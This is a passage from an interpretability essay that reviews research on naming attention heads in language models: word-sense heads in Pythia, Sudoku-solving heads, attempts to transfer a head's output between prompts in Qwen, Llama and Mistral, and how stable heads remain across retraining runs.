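The larger model did better, and head 1.14 appears in all three rows. To rank its heads, Rivière and Trott averaged five standardised scores, four based on attention to the cue under different conditions and one on how closely the head's attention followed $R^2$ during training. A head can have a high average while being unremarkable on some of these measures. For example, scores of 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 would average 2.4, which is above the 2 they give as an example of a high score.

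Even head 1.14 may do something simpler than separate word senses. It is in the first layer, so its score from "lamb" to "marinated" can depend only on those two tokens and the distance between them. A head that attended to nearby content words and ignored words like "of", "the" and "was" would pass all three controls.

One way to test this is to add a content word that fits both meanings, as in "the marinated, expensive lamb". A head that attends to clues to the meaning should attend more to "marinated", while a head that attends to content words in general might attend more to "expensive" because it is closer to "lamb". Rivière and Trott also leave open whether their heads attend to the modifiers of unambiguous nouns, as in "marinated pork". If they do, a name that mentions ambiguity would be too narrow, although the information the heads copy could still help the model interpret "lamb".

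### What happened without the word-sense heads

Rivière and Trott then tested whether the model depends on these heads. They set the candidate heads' query and key weights to zero, so that the tokens no longer affected where the heads attended, and left the OV circuits intact. For comparison, they did the same to other heads in the same layers.

In the 14M model, ablating the candidate heads lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than ablating the comparison heads, roughly a fifth of the intact model's value. In the 410M model, ablating the six heads with the highest average scores lowered $R^2$ by only 0.001 more than ablating the comparison heads, averaged across layers. There was no extra drop in layer 24, whose vectors fit the human ratings best.

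The heads that behaved more consistently therefore mattered much less. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model has other heads with overlapping functions, which is plausible because backup heads readily take over in the names task. But they measured the loss only on the original sentences, where the cue comes right before the noun, so a plain previous token head is enough to carry "marinated" to "lamb". The larger loss in the 14M model is good evidence that its candidate heads carry the adjective to the noun, but it doesn't show that they specifically attend to clues to meaning. Rivière and Trott similarly conclude that these heads may help separate noun senses without being general disambiguation heads.

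### A puzzle with rules that a program can check

Sudoku has exact rules, whereas deciding whether one word settles the meaning of another is partly a matter of judgement. The player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow trained a transformer with eight layers of eight heads on step-by-step solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each ordinary token represents one placement, such as a 7 in row 2, column 5. The analysis covers what the heads do at the marker that separates the digits given at the start from the moves that follow.

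Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to placements in one box, or in a block of three neighbouring rows or columns. This gives each head a region but not a function. To find the function, Kniazev and Fijalkow sorted the puzzles by a condition that the rules make relevant. For each digit $d$ and each column $S$ in a head's region, they separated the puzzles where $d$ already appears in $S$ from those where it doesn't. If $e(c,d)$ is the head's direct logit effect on placing $d$ in a cell $c$ of that column, they compared

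$$\mathbb{E}\left[e(c,d)\mid d\in S\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[e(c,d)\mid d\notin S\right].$$

The first average was negative and the second positive. If a column already has a 7, the head lowers the score of placing a 7 anywhere in that column and slightly raises the score of placing one in the other two columns of the block. If the column has no 7, the head raises the score of placing one there. Heads that specialise in rows or boxes follow the same pattern.

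A program can check whether a digit is present in any puzzle without examining the head, so the two averages include puzzles where the head did very little. A list of strongest examples would leave those puzzles out. The comparison keeps the digit and the column the same, while the context differs in a known way.

Independent evidence also supports presence as a useful condition for this model. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes to read the state of the board from the running vector. In the middle layers, the probes detected with perfect accuracy whether each digit was present in each row, column and box, but they identified the digit in a particular cell only about 80% of the time. When they altered the directions for presence to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the model's first choice changed in 99% of cases.

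They then mean-ablated three heads at the marker and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements (those that would repeat a digit). As a control, they measured the same change in another region of the same type.

| Head | Its region | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| 5.8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
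| 6.3 | Box 5 (the centre of the grid) | +0.937 | −0.108 |

Removing head 6.3 raises the logits of illegal placements in the central box by 0.937, which multiplies their exponentiated scores by about 2.6, but slightly lowers the logits of illegal placements in the control box. If the head discouraged repeated digits across the whole board, removing it would have raised the logits in both boxes.

The ablation covers only digits that are already present, so its results would look the same if removing head 6.3 raised every digit in the central box, legal or not. The direct effects make that unlikely, because they show such heads raising absent digits. Together, the two experiments fill most of a two-by-two table like the one in the first section, with the digit's presence replacing the word and the region replacing the context. They don't measure how often the model would make an illegal move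 without one of these heads, and several heads share some of the regions.

Kniazev and Fijalkow used an even tighter control on neurons in the last MLP layer, some of which respond when only one digit is possible in a particular cell. They took boards with two such cells and ablated the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 in that cell and rose by 0.66 in the other. Both measurements come from the same board and run, so differences between puzzles can't explain the gap.

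The puzzle heads could still be lexical, even though they clearly respond to the state of the board. Each token in this model identifies both a cell and a digit, so a head could read "7 in row 2, column 5" and lower the logit of every other 7 in column 5, whatever else is on the board. Such a head would pass all of these tests. Or the head could read information about several placements that earlier layers have gathered at one position. Forcing the head to attend to the same placement on many different boards would help separate the two explanations. If its output stayed the same on every board, the lexical explanation would be enough.

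Ordinary text rarely allows comparisons as clean as those in Sudoku, where the rules determine whether the condition holds, both outcomes are common, and another box provides a matched control. The "relevant content" proposed for the answer-selection head in Haiku is too vague for such a test. Words and contexts also tend to occur together. "Marinated" mostly appears near food, so a researcher would struggle to find natural passages where only the word or only the context changes. The main exceptions are formal patterns such as repeated tokens, brackets and indentation, and it is probably not a coincidence that the name "induction head" is based on one of these.

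### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A name such as "comparison head" can suggest that the head carries a request, such as finding the largest number, in a form that works in any prompt. In 2026, researchers tested this idea on three open Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters. They used 25 single-step questions each on arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as being odd or prime, the order of dates, and clock times.

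They collected four types of evidence about the heads.

| Evidence | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero and checked whether one kind of question suffered more than the others |
| Decodability | Tried to tell from the head's output which computation the prompt requested |
| Restoration | Removed the head, then put its original output back at some positions of the same prompt |
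| Transfer | Copied the head's output into a prompt that requested a different computation |

In a transfer test, the source prompt might be a request for the largest of four numbers, and the target prompt a request for the smallest of the same four. If the head's output encodes the request, copying that output from the source run into the target run should make the model more likely to answer with the largest number.

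Such a push doesn't by itself show that the computation transferred, because a head's output can also contain information about the answer or about the source prompt in general. The researchers therefore added two controls. The same-answer control used a source with the same answer but a different computation. In the matched-context control, the source and target called for the same computation but differed in wording or other context. The researchers counted a push as transfer of the computation only if it was clearly larger than in these controls.

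The table lists four of the heads, numbered from zero. A restoration value of 1 means that putting a head's output back at the prompt's tokens repaired all the damage from removing that head.

| Head | Kind of question | Restoration | Change in the log-probability of the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8.11 | Comparing numbers | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama 0.5 | Properties of numbers | 1.00 | +0.001 |
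| Mistral 25.12 | Order of dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Qwen 0.0 | Clock times | 0.82 | +1.21 |

The apparent success in the last row is not convincing, because the same measure rose by 1.34 in the matched-context control. Copying the output of Qwen 0.0 also made impossible answers more likely, so it seems to carry over much of the source prompt rather than a particular operation on times. In the main results, the researchers could largely restore eight heads or groups of heads at the prompt's tokens, but none of the eight passed the transfer test.

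The best candidate for an arithmetic head was head 23.12 in Qwen. Removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.26 on arithmetic and by at most 0.09 on any other kind of question. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired all of it. This suggests that the head supports the answer once the model starts to produce it, rather than carrying the request to add or multiply. The effect was also no longer specific to arithmetic when the researchers looked at complete answers. Removing the head spoiled 11 of 120 arithmetic answers (9%), compared with 10% on the worst-affected control task.

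Decodability was the least useful evidence for naming a head. The researchers could often decode the kind of question from the output of the selected heads, but they could do so equally well or better from random heads in the same layers. Information about the task seems to be widely available in these layers, so finding it in one head is weak evidence of that head's role.

The failed transfers don't prove that no head carries a request. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and kind of question. A negative result also means little unless the method can detect a portable request when one exists, so the researchers ran two positive controls. In the first, they took a direction already known to represent a task and added it to Qwen's running vector. This raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt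 explicitly asked for the opposite.

For the second positive control, they trained a small model three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of the three runs, the model represented the operation compactly enough for them to change it. Changing it raised how often the model gave the other operation's answer from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control of the same size. The other two runs formed no strong signal of this kind, so they can't show whether the method works.

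Both positive controls changed the running vector rather than a head's output, so it is still unknown whether the method would detect a head that carries one request when the prompt states another. The researchers had a similar result with two-step arithmetic in Qwen, such as $(a+b)\times c$. They could easily read from the running vector whether the first step was addition or subtraction, but steering along the direction they read this from never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. This makes a success rate above about 11% unlikely, though only for the direction and layer they tested.

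The size of the intervention may also matter. Many other heads can read the request stated in the target prompt, so a single head could carry a different request and still have little influence. When Feucht and colleagues moved a word's meaning from one translation prompt to another, the effect was strongest with about 80 heads, whereas here the researchers moved at most five. The edit that redirected the heads in the graph-fact study also changed the running vector itself. The results are a good reason not to name a single head after a computation just because the model needs the head there, but they don't show whether a larger group of heads carries the request.

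### The same role after retraining

A head's name may also fail to carry over to another model, even one with the same design and training data. Olsson and colleagues noted in 2022 that research on attention heads often assumes different models have the same types of head. They also distinguished heads that share an attention pattern from heads that share the circuits behind it. Saying that heads share circuits is a stronger claim because it includes what the heads write.

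Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well attention patterns survive retraining. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models with 2 to 12 layers, changing only the random seed between runs of the same configuration. Most configurations had 50 runs, and the two with the size of GPT-2 small had five each. For every head in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other run. The stability of head $h$ is

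$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\,\max_{g}\;\overline{\cos}\left(A_h,\,A_g^{(n)}\right).$$

$N$ is the number of runs, $n$ ranges over the other $N-1$ runs, and $g$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$. The cosine compares the two heads' full tables of attention weights, and the bar means an average over 100 prompts.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip remained when Bali and colleagues allowed a head to match a head in any layer, and it was larger in models with more layers. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so results from short prompts may overstate stability on the long passages that language models usually process.

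Two heads can have a high cosine similarity between their attention weights and still have different functions. Suppose two heads give 0.9 of their attention to the first token by default, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to a name and the other gives it to a comma. The cosine between their weights is 0.99, although the remaining 0.1 may be the only part that matters. The measure also ignores what the heads write to the residual stream.

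Part of the middle-layer dip may have a similar cause. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a middle layer resemble one another less than heads within an early or late layer. When all the heads in a layer are alike, any of them can be closely matched to a head in another run. A middle-layer head has fewer potential matches, so its stability would be lower even if retraining changed every layer equally.

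The dip is still a concern for naming because the heads hardest to name from their examples are often in the middle layers, like the answer-selection head in Haiku. The largest models in the experiment were the size of GPT-2 small, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in a model like Haiku. In later layers, removing less stable heads also tended to harm the model's predictions more than removing other heads in the same layer, though the correlations were small and noisy.

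Stability depends partly on how a model is trained. When Bali and colleagues switched from the Adam training method to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently, heads in the deeper models became more stable with almost no change in performance. They also report that the running vector is more stable than the heads that write to it. They used a different similarity measure for the running vector, so the values aren't directly comparable, but the result is consistent with different training runs dividing the same work differently among their heads.

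Simple roles are the most likely to recur across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed previous token heads through repeated training runs of four Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In the larger models, these heads developed earlier in training and their attention to the previous token reached a higher peak. The name applies fairly well across this family, but researchers can't assume that the heads appear at the same stage or act equally strongly in every model.

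In the nine further runs of Pythia-14M, attention to the word-sense cue rose at nearly the same stage as in the original, but the head with the most attention to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others. A label for "head 3.1" therefore doesn't carry over to another run, and a researcher has to find the corresponding head again by its behaviour. Rivière and Trott repeated only the initial search on these runs, not the three controls. In the original run, one head from that search kept attending to "marinated" after they inserted "sort of", while another switched to "of", so the heads found in the other runs could be of either kind.
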